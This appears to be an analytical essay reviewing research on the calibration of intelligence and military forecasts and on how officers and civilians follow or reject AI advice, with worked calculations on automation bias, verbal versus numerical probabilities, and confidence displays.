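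Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used a similar method on 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports and found much larger errors. A rough calculation from their grouped results suggests that the forecasts averaged 43 percent, but only about 18 percent of the events happened. This looks more like the false-positive bias than plain overconfidence. Events rated at around 30 percent happened only 3 percent of the time, but if the analysts had simply been overconfident, those events would have happened more than 30 percent of the time.

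An agency's accuracy can also change quickly. Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examines nearly 200 American assessments of which countries intended to build nuclear weapons. According to its online appendix, judgments worded as certain were right in 6 of 14 cases in 1957 and 1958, and in 29 of 31 cases from 1960 to 1966.

The table compares judgments stated at between 70 and 80 percent.

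| Judgments | Stated probability | Share that proved true |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Friedman's survey | 80 percent | 55 percent |
| Canadian forecasts, 2005–2011 | 75 percent | about 90 percent, from the fitted correction |
| Ten intelligence products (Lehner and colleagues) | 80 percent | 82 percent |
| US intelligence reports, 2012–2014 (Stastny and Lehner) | about 70 percent | 33 percent |
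| US nuclear assessments, 1957–1958 | 75 percent | 35 percent |
| US nuclear assessments, 1960–1966 | 75 percent | 76 percent |

Some of these shares come from few cases. The fourth row covers 24 forecasts and the fifth covers 17.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured the forecasts. Stastny and Lehner had five analysts give their own forecasts, read each report and then say what probability it implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and those they attributed to the reports, so the reports' accuracy scores may partly reflect the readers' opinions. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. This is a serious weakness in the audit, but it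 also shows that some reports gave their readers little information about the odds.

Accountability could explain the Canadians' caution. They had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and policymakers, while Friedman's officials faced no penalty for a bold answer. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on questions that mattered more to policymakers, which fits this explanation. Friedman also thinks that an organisation's procedures may correct its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. But several agencies had also reviewed the reports that Stastny and Lehner studied, and those reports seemed to overstate the chance that events would happen.

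A training experiment gives further reason to doubt that accountability is the full explanation. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on the populations of large cities. Because little was at stake, they expected the analysts to be overconfident. When asked for ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right figure, the analysts were overconfident and gave ranges that were far too narrow. But when they judged statements true or false and rated their confidence, they were underconfident. An officer's calibration on one kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to their calibration on another, even when the subject is the same.

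The difficulty of the questions probably also matters. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the analysts got about 80 percent of the true-or-false questions right before training. The Canadian forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent 94 percent of the time, so they may have been easy too. Yet the harder forecasts in that audit were more underconfident, which caution explains better than easy questions do. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same underconfidence in a larger set of forecasts, and the reports' most important judgments were as accurate as the rest.

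Unlike people taking a survey, analysts can leave out an event they know little about, or write that it "could" happen. In the larger Canadian set, 1,609 of 3,622 forecasts could not be scored. The analysts still did far better than guessing when all of these were counted as 50 percent, but an audit cannot include the forecasts they chose not to write.

Mandel and Barnes also excluded conditional forecasts, those of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", from the Canadian audit. These made up 15 percent of the judgments they collected. They are the forecasts most like a win probability, because a commander wants to know whether the force will take the town if it attacks at a particular place.

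### Feedback, hindsight and training

Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are well calibrated, and both soon learn whether they were right. Officials rarely get such feedback. Every class in Friedman's study told him that it was new to them, and *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy.

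People's memories of their forecasts are less reliable than written records. Lehner and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts' memories of their forecasts shifted 10 to 15 percent towards what had happened. Someone who gave an event a 60 percent chance might remember saying 70 if it happened and 50 if it did not. Vague wording makes this easier, since "may occur" can later seem to have meant either likely or unlikely. Gathering more information also tends to raise confidence more than accuracy.

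Miller concludes that American analysts improved in the 1960s by learning from their early failures. In the appendix, Miller tests other explanations and finds them weaker. For example, new spy satellites mostly watched countries other than those where the assessments improved. But the assessments covered the next ten years by default, so the analysts could have seen only some of their mistakes by 1960.

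Friedman tested a much quicker method, in which a randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a chart to show it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not read it. That is a useful improvement for two minutes' work, but the score is still worse than they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. Friedman tested the officials only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

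Caution helps only people who are overconfident. Kelly and Mandel's analysts took a commercial course lasting three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. Afterwards their ranges were much better calibrated, but they became more underconfident on the true-or-false questions. The course seems to have lowered their confidence generally without teaching them when to be confident. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the change. Giving Friedman's briefing to forecasters who resemble the Canadians could make them worse.

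### Checking a machine's estimate against intuition

Suppose a well-calibrated AI adviser gives an attack a 60 percent chance of success, while the commander instinctively puts it at 90 percent. If the commander is as overconfident as the officials Friedman studied, attacks that feel 90 percent likely to succeed will succeed about 57 percent of the time. Corrected for that overconfidence, the commander's estimate nearly matches the AI's, but the commander sees a 30-point gap and may dismiss the AI's estimate as too cautious. Averaging the two original estimates gives 75 percent, so a commander who does this will wrongly go ahead if the attack is worthwhile only above a two-thirds chance.

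Agreement between an AI adviser and a commander can also mislead. If both are overconfident and both estimate a 90 percent chance, each estimate seems to confirm the other, even though the true chance may be close to 60 percent.

Friedman advises officials to treat things they think likely as closer to 60 percent than 90, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. That rule is reasonable for a source with no record, but it does harm when applied to a calibrated adviser. At the same two-thirds threshold, a commander who cuts a sound 90 percent estimate to 60 will call off an attack worth making. A staff needs separate records of the machine's and the commander's accuracy to choose the right correction, and it should write down the commander's estimate before showing him or her the machine's.

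The reasons behind an estimate can also help officials when those reasons point to a different conclusion. Stastny and Lehner's readers gave their own forecasts before and after seeing each report. In 153 cases they moved towards the forecast they thought the report implied, and fewer than half of those moves made them more accurate. In 37 cases they moved the other way, and 32 of those moves made them more accurate. Some readers also knew of events since the report's publication, which probably explains part of the gain. But the reports also gave readers evidence they could use to question the conclusion, which a commander who sees only a percentage doesn't get.

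## Experiments on following and rejecting machine advice

An officer who disagrees with an AI adviser has to decide which of them to believe. Researchers study such choices by asking people for a judgment, showing them a machine's advice and letting them revise their answer. The researchers know the right answer, so they can tell whether each revision helped. People rely on the machine too much when they drop a right answer for wrong advice, and too little when they keep a wrong answer despite right advice.

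One such mistake does not prove a bias. If an adviser is right nine times in ten and a person working alone is right half the time, the person should usually follow the advice, and will sometimes make a mistake by doing so. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* therefore judges people by whether their reliance changes with the quality of the advice, rather than by how much they trust it.

Some experiments cannot show whether people would rely less on a less accurate AI. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, participants chose which of two countries had more people, and the AI always recommended the other one. Its advice was therefore right only when the participant's first answer was wrong. The researchers could still count helpful and harmful changes of mind.

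Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing problems the machine does not flag). To measure omissions, they need a task in which something goes wrong and the machine gives no alert.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems. People with the computer missed events when it failed to prompt them, and followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2004 Mary Cummings warned of such automation bias in military command and control, where operators have little time to check a recommendation.

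People may also defer to an AI they know almost nothing about. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a set of scanning results. None of those working alone chose person C. In another group, which was told that an AI had identified C, 35 percent chose C, and many explained their choice by saying that AI does not make mistakes.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

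Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and trained, and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

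Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest combined scores switched their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent for people with middle scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among people who know nothing about it, excessive trust among those who know a little, and better-judged reliance among those who know a lot.

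The curve shows only how often people switched, so a low rate could reflect good judgment or stubbornness. Some evidence supports good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. But the top of the curve is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI fully correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people who know more about it may differ in other ways.

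People who were better at the task also switched less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. That is sensible, since someone who is good at a task has less to gain from advice.

### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts errors only in the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

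Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone than civilians to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

The 516 cadet trials and 1,592 civilian trials behind these percentages appear to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. In rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Both rates are about twice the headline figures, but civilians were still misled more often than cadets.

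The 45 percent figure is harder to interpret because it seems to include people who kept their first answer when it already matched the AI's recommendation. Suppose half the advice was correct and people's first answers were as accurate as during practice, when cadets got 77 percent right and civilians 52 percent. Then about 200 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" and about 410 of the civilians' 718 would be cases of agreement. Cadets would have rejected about half of the corrections they were offered, and civilians about four fifths. These are rough estimates, since the time limit and hidden features may have changed people's accuracy. But the two groups may well have rejected good advice at different rates, even though the published rates are almost equal.

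Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an answer is an imperfect sign of aversion, because a person may simply be confident in it. They also could not test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to revise their answers in rounds without advice.

Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They switched 8.5 percent of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Civilians switched about equally often in every case. The cadets' response was reasonable given what they had been told but could not help them, because the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. A vendor's unsupported claim of thorough testing could win officers' trust in the same way.

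### Whether military training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain why cadets followed less wrong advice, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' skill at identifying aircraft offers another explanation. Suppose everyone believes the adviser is right 70 percent of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own. When the adviser disagrees with a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time, the chance that the cadet is right is

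$$\frac{0.77 \times 0.30}{0.77 \times 0.30 + 0.23 \times 0.70} \approx 59\%$$

The cadet should keep the first answer. For a civilian who is right 52 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 32 percent, so the civilian should switch. The two would behave differently even if they had the same attitude to machines and neither was biased.

Kahn and colleagues accounted for such differences with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how cadets differ from civilians with the same practice score, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex. Cadets still had about 60 percent lower odds of following wrong advice. Practice scores had no clear effect, which makes skill a less likely explanation for the gap.

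But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Someone who is right half the time in the long run has about a 19% chance of getting at least four of them right. Adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of the real difference in skill, and the rest appears as an effect of being a cadet. The practice rounds also had no time limit, so they could not measure how well people identify aircraft under time pressure.

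The regression also cannot separate the effect of being at West Point from that of the survey date, because all the civilians took part in 2022 and all the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person probably still knew little about AI. But people had three more years to see AI make mistakes, and the cadets were more sceptical of its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while many more civilians agreed than disagreed. The cadets' scepticism could come from West Point, the intervening years or both. Surveying a civilian group in 2025 would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

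The comparison also mixes nationality with military education, since the civilians came from nine countries and the regression does not adjust for country. And West Point selects its students before it trains them. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would better show what the training adds, and randomly assigning some cadets to a course on AI advice would be better still. The study is good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than these civilians, but the evidence that training was the reason is weak.

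The result might not apply to other tasks. Cadets could compare the wing in the picture with the one in the guide, but a commander has no such guide to check whether a river crossing will succeed.

### Advice about using force

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much heavier reliance on machine advice than the West Point study did. In two experiments, participants identified people as enemies or civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 percent. They were more willing to change their minds when their first answer was wrong, so they had some sense of when they needed help. They were less willing to reclassify a civilian as an enemy than an enemy as a civilian. People may therefore resist bad advice to use force more than bad advice to hold back.

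*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

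The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion. The term fits only if the machine's advice was better than the participants' own judgment. If people have good reason to think an AI system is less reliable than an intelligence officer, approving fewer of its strikes is ordinary caution. Approval rates alone cannot distinguish aversion from caution. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. Still, it is useful evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends.

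### What senior officers say they trust

Studies of experienced officers are especially valuable because cadets have not yet commanded anyone. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged 36 to 55 (Lushenko, *AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Each officer read nine short scenarios in which the US Army used a new AI technology in a major war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, including the AI's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilian deaths and the contribution to the mission, and compared ratings across scenarios to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

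Officers rated their trust in each system from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). The most precise systems averaged 0.70 and the least precise 0.59. Systems that shared control with a human averaged 0.68, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which fell to an average of 0.47 in scenarios with the most deaths. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia had no clear effect.

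These officers did not trust AI unconditionally, but the survey cannot show whether they would use its advice well. No officer made a judgment, received advice or had a chance to revise a judgment. An officer who gives a system a trust score of 0.7 might still check every recommendation, while one who gives it 0.5 might follow its advice when tired.

The scenarios also told officers the outcome, including how many civilians had died and how much the AI had helped the mission. A commander has to decide whether to trust an adviser before knowing any of that. As with the raid on bin Laden's compound, a good result may make the advice behind it look better than it was. Many of the scenarios also concerned systems that carry out strikes or relay messages, so officers may have been thinking of weapons and equipment rather than an adviser that compares plans.

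### Time pressure, workload and a run of correct advice

Checking advice takes time and attention, which are scarce in combat. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who receives a rapid list of targets from a drone's AI and overlooks a civilian aircraft among them. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but Horowitz and Kahn's results are consistent with it. People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined tighter time limits with better-hidden aircraft, so the study does not show how much of the increase was due to time. It is also reasonable for people to rely more on advice when they can see less.

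Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen even to a careful staff. Suppose the staff starts with no idea how often its adviser is wrong. After *n* correct recommendations in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is

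$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

The estimated chance of a mistake is 10 percent after eight correct recommendations and 1 percent after 98. If a check takes 1 unit of effort and always catches a mistake that would do harm equivalent to 50 units, checking is worthwhile only while the chance of a mistake is above 2 percent. The staff would therefore stop checking after 48 correct recommendations. If a heavy workload raised the effort of a check to 5 units, they would stop after eight.

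Stopping the checks is sensible as long as future cases resemble past ones. An adviser that has correctly identified 48 tanks in open desert may fail when the enemy moves into a city or starts using decoys, and the staff would be slow to notice because it no longer checks. Errors of omission are especially hard to catch, since a threat that the machine has missed produces no recommendation to examine. Occasional random checks would take little effort and could reveal a change in the adviser's accuracy.

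Working with a machine can also weaken the judgment needed to check it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kinds of errors after the researchers took it away. Officers who train for months with one AI adviser may come to share its mistakes, and their agreement with it would then be poor evidence that it is right.

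Researchers are also studying when to show the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compares showing an AI's answer immediately with withholding it until the person asks for it or has made a first decision. Whatever the effect on accuracy, a staff that records an officer's own answer before showing the AI's can tell whether the officer agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

### From identifying aircraft to judging a plan

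None of these experiments tested how people respond to a win probability for a whole operation. In most of them the advice was a single answer or recommendation, such as "enemy" or "strike this target". A participant could only accept or reject it. A commander who hears that an attack has an 80 percent chance of success can also move part of the way towards that figure. Psychologists often measure such movement as a weight:

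$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A commander who starts with an estimate of 50 percent, receives advice of 80 percent and settles on 65 has given the advice a weight of one half. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the commander and the adviser have been. A large weight may also affect the decision less than a small one. If the threshold for attacking is two thirds, a move from 50 to 65 percent doesn't change the decision, but a move from 65 to 68 does.

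"Wrong advice" also has a different meaning when an adviser estimates a plan's chance of success. Researchers can check advice that an aircraft is friendly or hostile against the aircraft's true identity. A single failed plan is weak evidence about whether its 80 percent rating was accurate, so researchers could identify automation bias only over many operations.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would put officers in charge of a long series of simulated operations and set the true chance of success for each. Some officers would get a calibrated adviser and others an overconfident one. For each operation, an officer would write down an estimate, see the adviser's, revise their own and decide whether to attack. The researchers would then compare how much each group gained or lost. The results would show how officers use probabilities, although the simulations would lack the danger and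 confusion of real operations.

The experiment should also test whether officers notice omissions. In some operations, the adviser's estimate could fail to account for a fact in the officers' own briefing, such as a damaged bridge on the only road to the objective. An officer who still accepts the 80 percent estimate makes much the same error as participants in the 1999 flight task who missed events because the computer did not prompt them.

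## Experiments on how a probability is presented

An AI adviser that rates an attack 80 percent likely to succeed could show the commander "80 percent", "very likely", "70 to 90 percent" or a green light. The commander may act on one of these and hesitate over another, even though the estimate is the same.

Military and intelligence organisations have often preferred to express probability in words rather than numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, quote a 2015 memorandum in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency says it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. They add that under US Army manuals, planners should find the plan with the best chance of success, but do not necessarily have to state that chance. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to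 Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". That phrase ranks the option above the others but does not indicate whether its chance of success was high enough to justify sending the soldiers.

### What readers take a word to mean

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35. He asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

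Agencies have tried to solve this problem with official dictionaries that give each phrase a range of probabilities, but readers don't reliably follow them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) presents alternative dictionaries based on evidence of how people use the words. Readers understood these better than the ones used by the UN's climate panel, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

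Readers also understand a probability phrase better when its numerical range is printed beside it. In a 2014 paper, David Budescu and colleagues studied how people in 24 countries interpreted the phrases used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. When the numerical range appeared next to the phrase, their interpretations moved towards the official meaning and they distinguished better between phrases. The participants were members of the public reading about the climate, so the size of the benefit for officers is unknown.

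Expressing a probability in words instead of a number also loses detail. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match common verbal expressions, including some recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

A simple calculation suggests that misreading a probability reduces accuracy more than rounding it. Suppose a scale divides the range from 0 to 100 percent into seven equal steps, and calibrated forecasts are spread evenly within each step. Replacing every forecast with the middle of its step adds (1/7)²/12, or about 0.0017, to the Brier score. If the writer means 65 percent and the reader understands 85, the misreading adds 0.2², or 0.04, more than 20 times as much. Rounding can still change a decision near a threshold.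 On such a scale 72 and 85 percent are both "very likely", but only 85 percent meets the requirement for an attack that needs at least an 80 percent chance of success.

### Numbers and the willingness to act

Critics of numerical estimates worry that a figure such as 65 percent looks more scientific than it is and makes leaders more willing to take risky action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this by giving people fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Half the participants read the odds in words and half in percentages. Each then rated, on a seven-point scale, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information.

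Stating probabilities as numbers instead of words did not make people more willing to act. Among 199 students at the US Air Force's Air University, most of them serving officers, average support for a hostage rescue was 5.33 when the probabilities were in words and 4.52 when they were in numbers. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support for acting also fell among 1,458 members of the public. But among 208 officials at the National War College, who read all three proposals, the overall drop was only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes mainly from one scenario. There is stronger evidence against the critics' claim that numbers make people more willing to act, because numbers did not consistently raise support for acting in any scenario.

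The choice of numbers may explain some of the caution. The table compares the words and percentages in the rescue proposal with the usual meanings of those words, according to a 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz.

| Event in the rescue proposal | Word shown | Number shown | Usual reading of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65 percent | 69 percent |
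| If they are there, the rescuers retrieve them alive | Very likely | 80 percent | 85 percent |
| Soldiers are wounded or killed | Even chance | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Civilians are wounded or killed | Unlikely | 35 percent | 16 percent |

Participants who saw numbers were told that the rescue had a 52 percent chance of success and a 35 percent chance of harming civilians. Those who saw words had a diagram showing the order of the terms, but it gave no percentages. If they read the words in the usual way, they would have thought the rescue had a 59 percent chance of success and less than half the risk to civilians. Some of the lower support among those who saw numbers may therefore have come from the worse odds rather than the use of numbers.

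Friedman and colleagues could not say whether participants who saw numbers were more cautious because they weighed the risks more carefully or simply because they disliked numerical judgments. Confusion seems a poor explanation, since these participants were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions. The practical lesson for a commander is much the same under either of the first two explanations. If a commander doesn't realize that "unlikely" means a 35 percent chance of killing civilians, the caution that follows from seeing the number corrects that misunderstanding.

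### Estimating in numbers

The second 2017 experiment looked at people who produce estimates. The War College officials and another 1,561 members of the public judged 35 statements, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used phrases. They also gave extreme answers more often, and their answers were an average of 26 points from 50 percent, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. The gap in Brier scores came mostly from the weakest performers. Leaving out the worst quarter of officials reduced it to 5 percent, and among the better half it was too small to distinguish from chance.

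The size of the gap also depends on how a phrase is converted to a number for scoring. With two other methods, the gap was 6 and 8 percent. A person who wants to show a little doubt may write "95 percent" in a blank space but pick "very likely" from a list, so the answer format could produce part of the gap.

These results matter for AI advisers that ask officers for inputs, such as the chance that a bridge will hold, because an overconfident answer will distort the win probability. Friedman and colleagues still favour numbers on balance, because they expect training to correct the problem. In Friedman's later experiment, two minutes of reading made officials more cautious, which gives that view some support.

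### Ranges and colours

The 2017 experiments did not test ranges or colours, but either could affect a decision that depends on a threshold. A commander who needs at least a two-thirds chance of success cannot tell from "60 to 80 percent" whether to attack. The range might show how far several models disagree, how much the result varied between batches of simulations, or how far new reconnaissance could move the estimate, so it needs a label stating which of these it shows.

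When software shows a colour instead of a probability, it hides someone else's decision about what chance of success is high enough. One cut-off cannot suit attacks with very different gains and losses. Suppose the software shows green above 70 percent and red below it. An attack that gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 400 if it fails needs an 80 percent chance of success to break even. At 75 percent the screen shows green, although the attack loses 25 on average. Another attack gains 100 but loses only 50, so it breaks even at one third. At 50 percent the screen shows red, although the attack gains 25 on average.

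The US Department of Homeland Security replaced its colour-coded public terrorism warnings with tiers such as "elevated" and "imminent". Friedman and colleagues note that neither system corresponds to clear probabilities, though the colours may have been worse.

### Telling users how reliable an aid is

In some military experiments, researchers have told participants how often an automated aid is right and then measured how they used it. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises Canadian research on a device meant to stop soldiers shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser signal, and a unit on a friendly soldier's helmet responds. If there is no response, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose equipment has failed.

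How a soldier should treat a target that does not answer depends on how often the equipment fails. Suppose half the targets are enemies and half are friendly soldiers. If the equipment of 10 percent of the friendly soldiers fails, about 91 percent of the targets that do not answer are enemies. If 40 percent have failed equipment, the figure is 71 percent, so nearly three in ten of the targets that do not answer are friendly.

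Participants in the Canadian experiments had trouble estimating the device's reliability from experience. When the researchers told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became more appropriate. To judge this, the researchers calculated how readily a person should call a target hostile at each level of reliability and compared participants' behaviour with that standard.

A later experiment in the series tested the design of the display. A symbol that faded as reliability fell helped people tell friends from enemies. People relied on the identification more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were shown separately.

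Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, found a more limited benefit. Seventy volunteers searched sonar images for mines with an aid that was right 83 percent of the time. One setting of the aid raised false alarms on 12 percent of the images without a mine. The other raised them on 24 percent but missed fewer mines. The researchers told half the volunteers which setting was in use.

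Volunteers who knew the aid's setting trusted it more and were about equally ready to report a mine under both settings. Uninformed volunteers reported mines more readily when the aid raised more alarms. Knowing the setting did not make anyone better at finding mines. Volunteers were right about 84 percent of the time without the aid, once they had practised, and 81 or 82 percent with it. An operator and an aid of about this quality could together be right about 90 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated and the operator combined the two judgments perfectly. Greater trust in an aid is therefore poor evidence that people are using it well.

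The figure given to volunteers was also hard to use. According to the script, the aid would raise false alarms on 24 percent of "the trials", but the true share was 12 percent because only half the images lacked a mine. Even with a correct false-alarm rate, an operator would not know how likely a particular alert is to be right. In the experiment's high-alarm setting, 45 of 57 alerts were right, or 79 percent. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, less than 4 percent of the same aid's alerts would be right. An aid tested where mines are common will therefore need a different figure for waters where they are rare.

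### Confidence that changes from case to case

A user who knows only an aid's overall reliability cannot tell which of its recommendations to doubt. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, 30 instructor pilots flew 28 simulated approaches each with an aid that helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

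Other studies have found no such gain. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested an aid that recommended uncrewed vehicles for missions and was right 75 percent of the time. People used the advice more accurately when they could see how the aid had reached it, but displaying its confidence did not help. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people using an aid that helps ships avoid collisions did better after an explanation of what the aid took into account, but that a confidence measure brought no further improvement.

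The difference may arise because confidence helps only when it separates good advice from bad. Suppose an aid is right 75 percent of the time and a person alone is right 70 percent of the time. If the aid always reports 75 percent confidence, the person should always follow it and will be right 75 percent of the time. If the aid can identify half the cases as 95 percent reliable and the other half as 55 percent, the person should follow it only in the first half. The aid's resolution then raises the person's accuracy to 82.5 percent. An explanation can help in a similar way by letting the user notice that the aid has left something out.

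Changing the display can also do harm. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports an experiment in which active-duty US soldiers in a virtual street had to decide from an approaching figure's camouflage whether it was friend or enemy. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots showed a computer's estimate of the probability that the figure was an enemy. Neither display reduced errors overall.

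The soldiers were normally cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy. With the displays, that caution disappeared for figures who started far away. When soldiers called such a figure an enemy, they were wrong about 18 percent of the time with a plain outline and 33 percent with the dots. These rates are uncertain because the analysis covers only 29 soldiers. The computer's estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer, so the soldiers seem to have relied on it most when it was least accurate.

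The wording of advice can have a similar effect. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots dealt with icing without an aid, with a display of the aircraft's condition, or with a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but inaccurate ones left pilots worse off than having no aid, especially when they gave commands. By analogy, an adviser that shows "60 percent, if the bridge is intact" may be safer than one that shows "attack".

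### What people learn from an AI's confidence

A commander who works with an adviser for months may also pick up its way of expressing doubt. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, published in November 2026, tested whether this could be useful. Three hundred untrained volunteers looked at images of white blood cells and stated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw a prediction after each one from an AI that was right about 94 percent of the time. Finally, they took a test of 180 images without seeing answers or AI predictions.

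The researchers showed the same AI to three groups in different ways:

- One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for so accurate a system because it had learned from human judgments.
- Another saw recalibrated probabilities. These matched the AI's accuracy, so more than 80 percent of them were at most 10 percent or at least 90.
- The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

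Only the first group became better calibrated. Their calibration error, as a part of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, while the other groups barely changed. Before seeing the AI, a typical volunteer's "90 percent" was worth about 65 percent. In the final test it was worth about 77 percent in the first group. (These conversions use the researchers' average measure of overconfidence and ignore a small general tilt towards "non-blast".)

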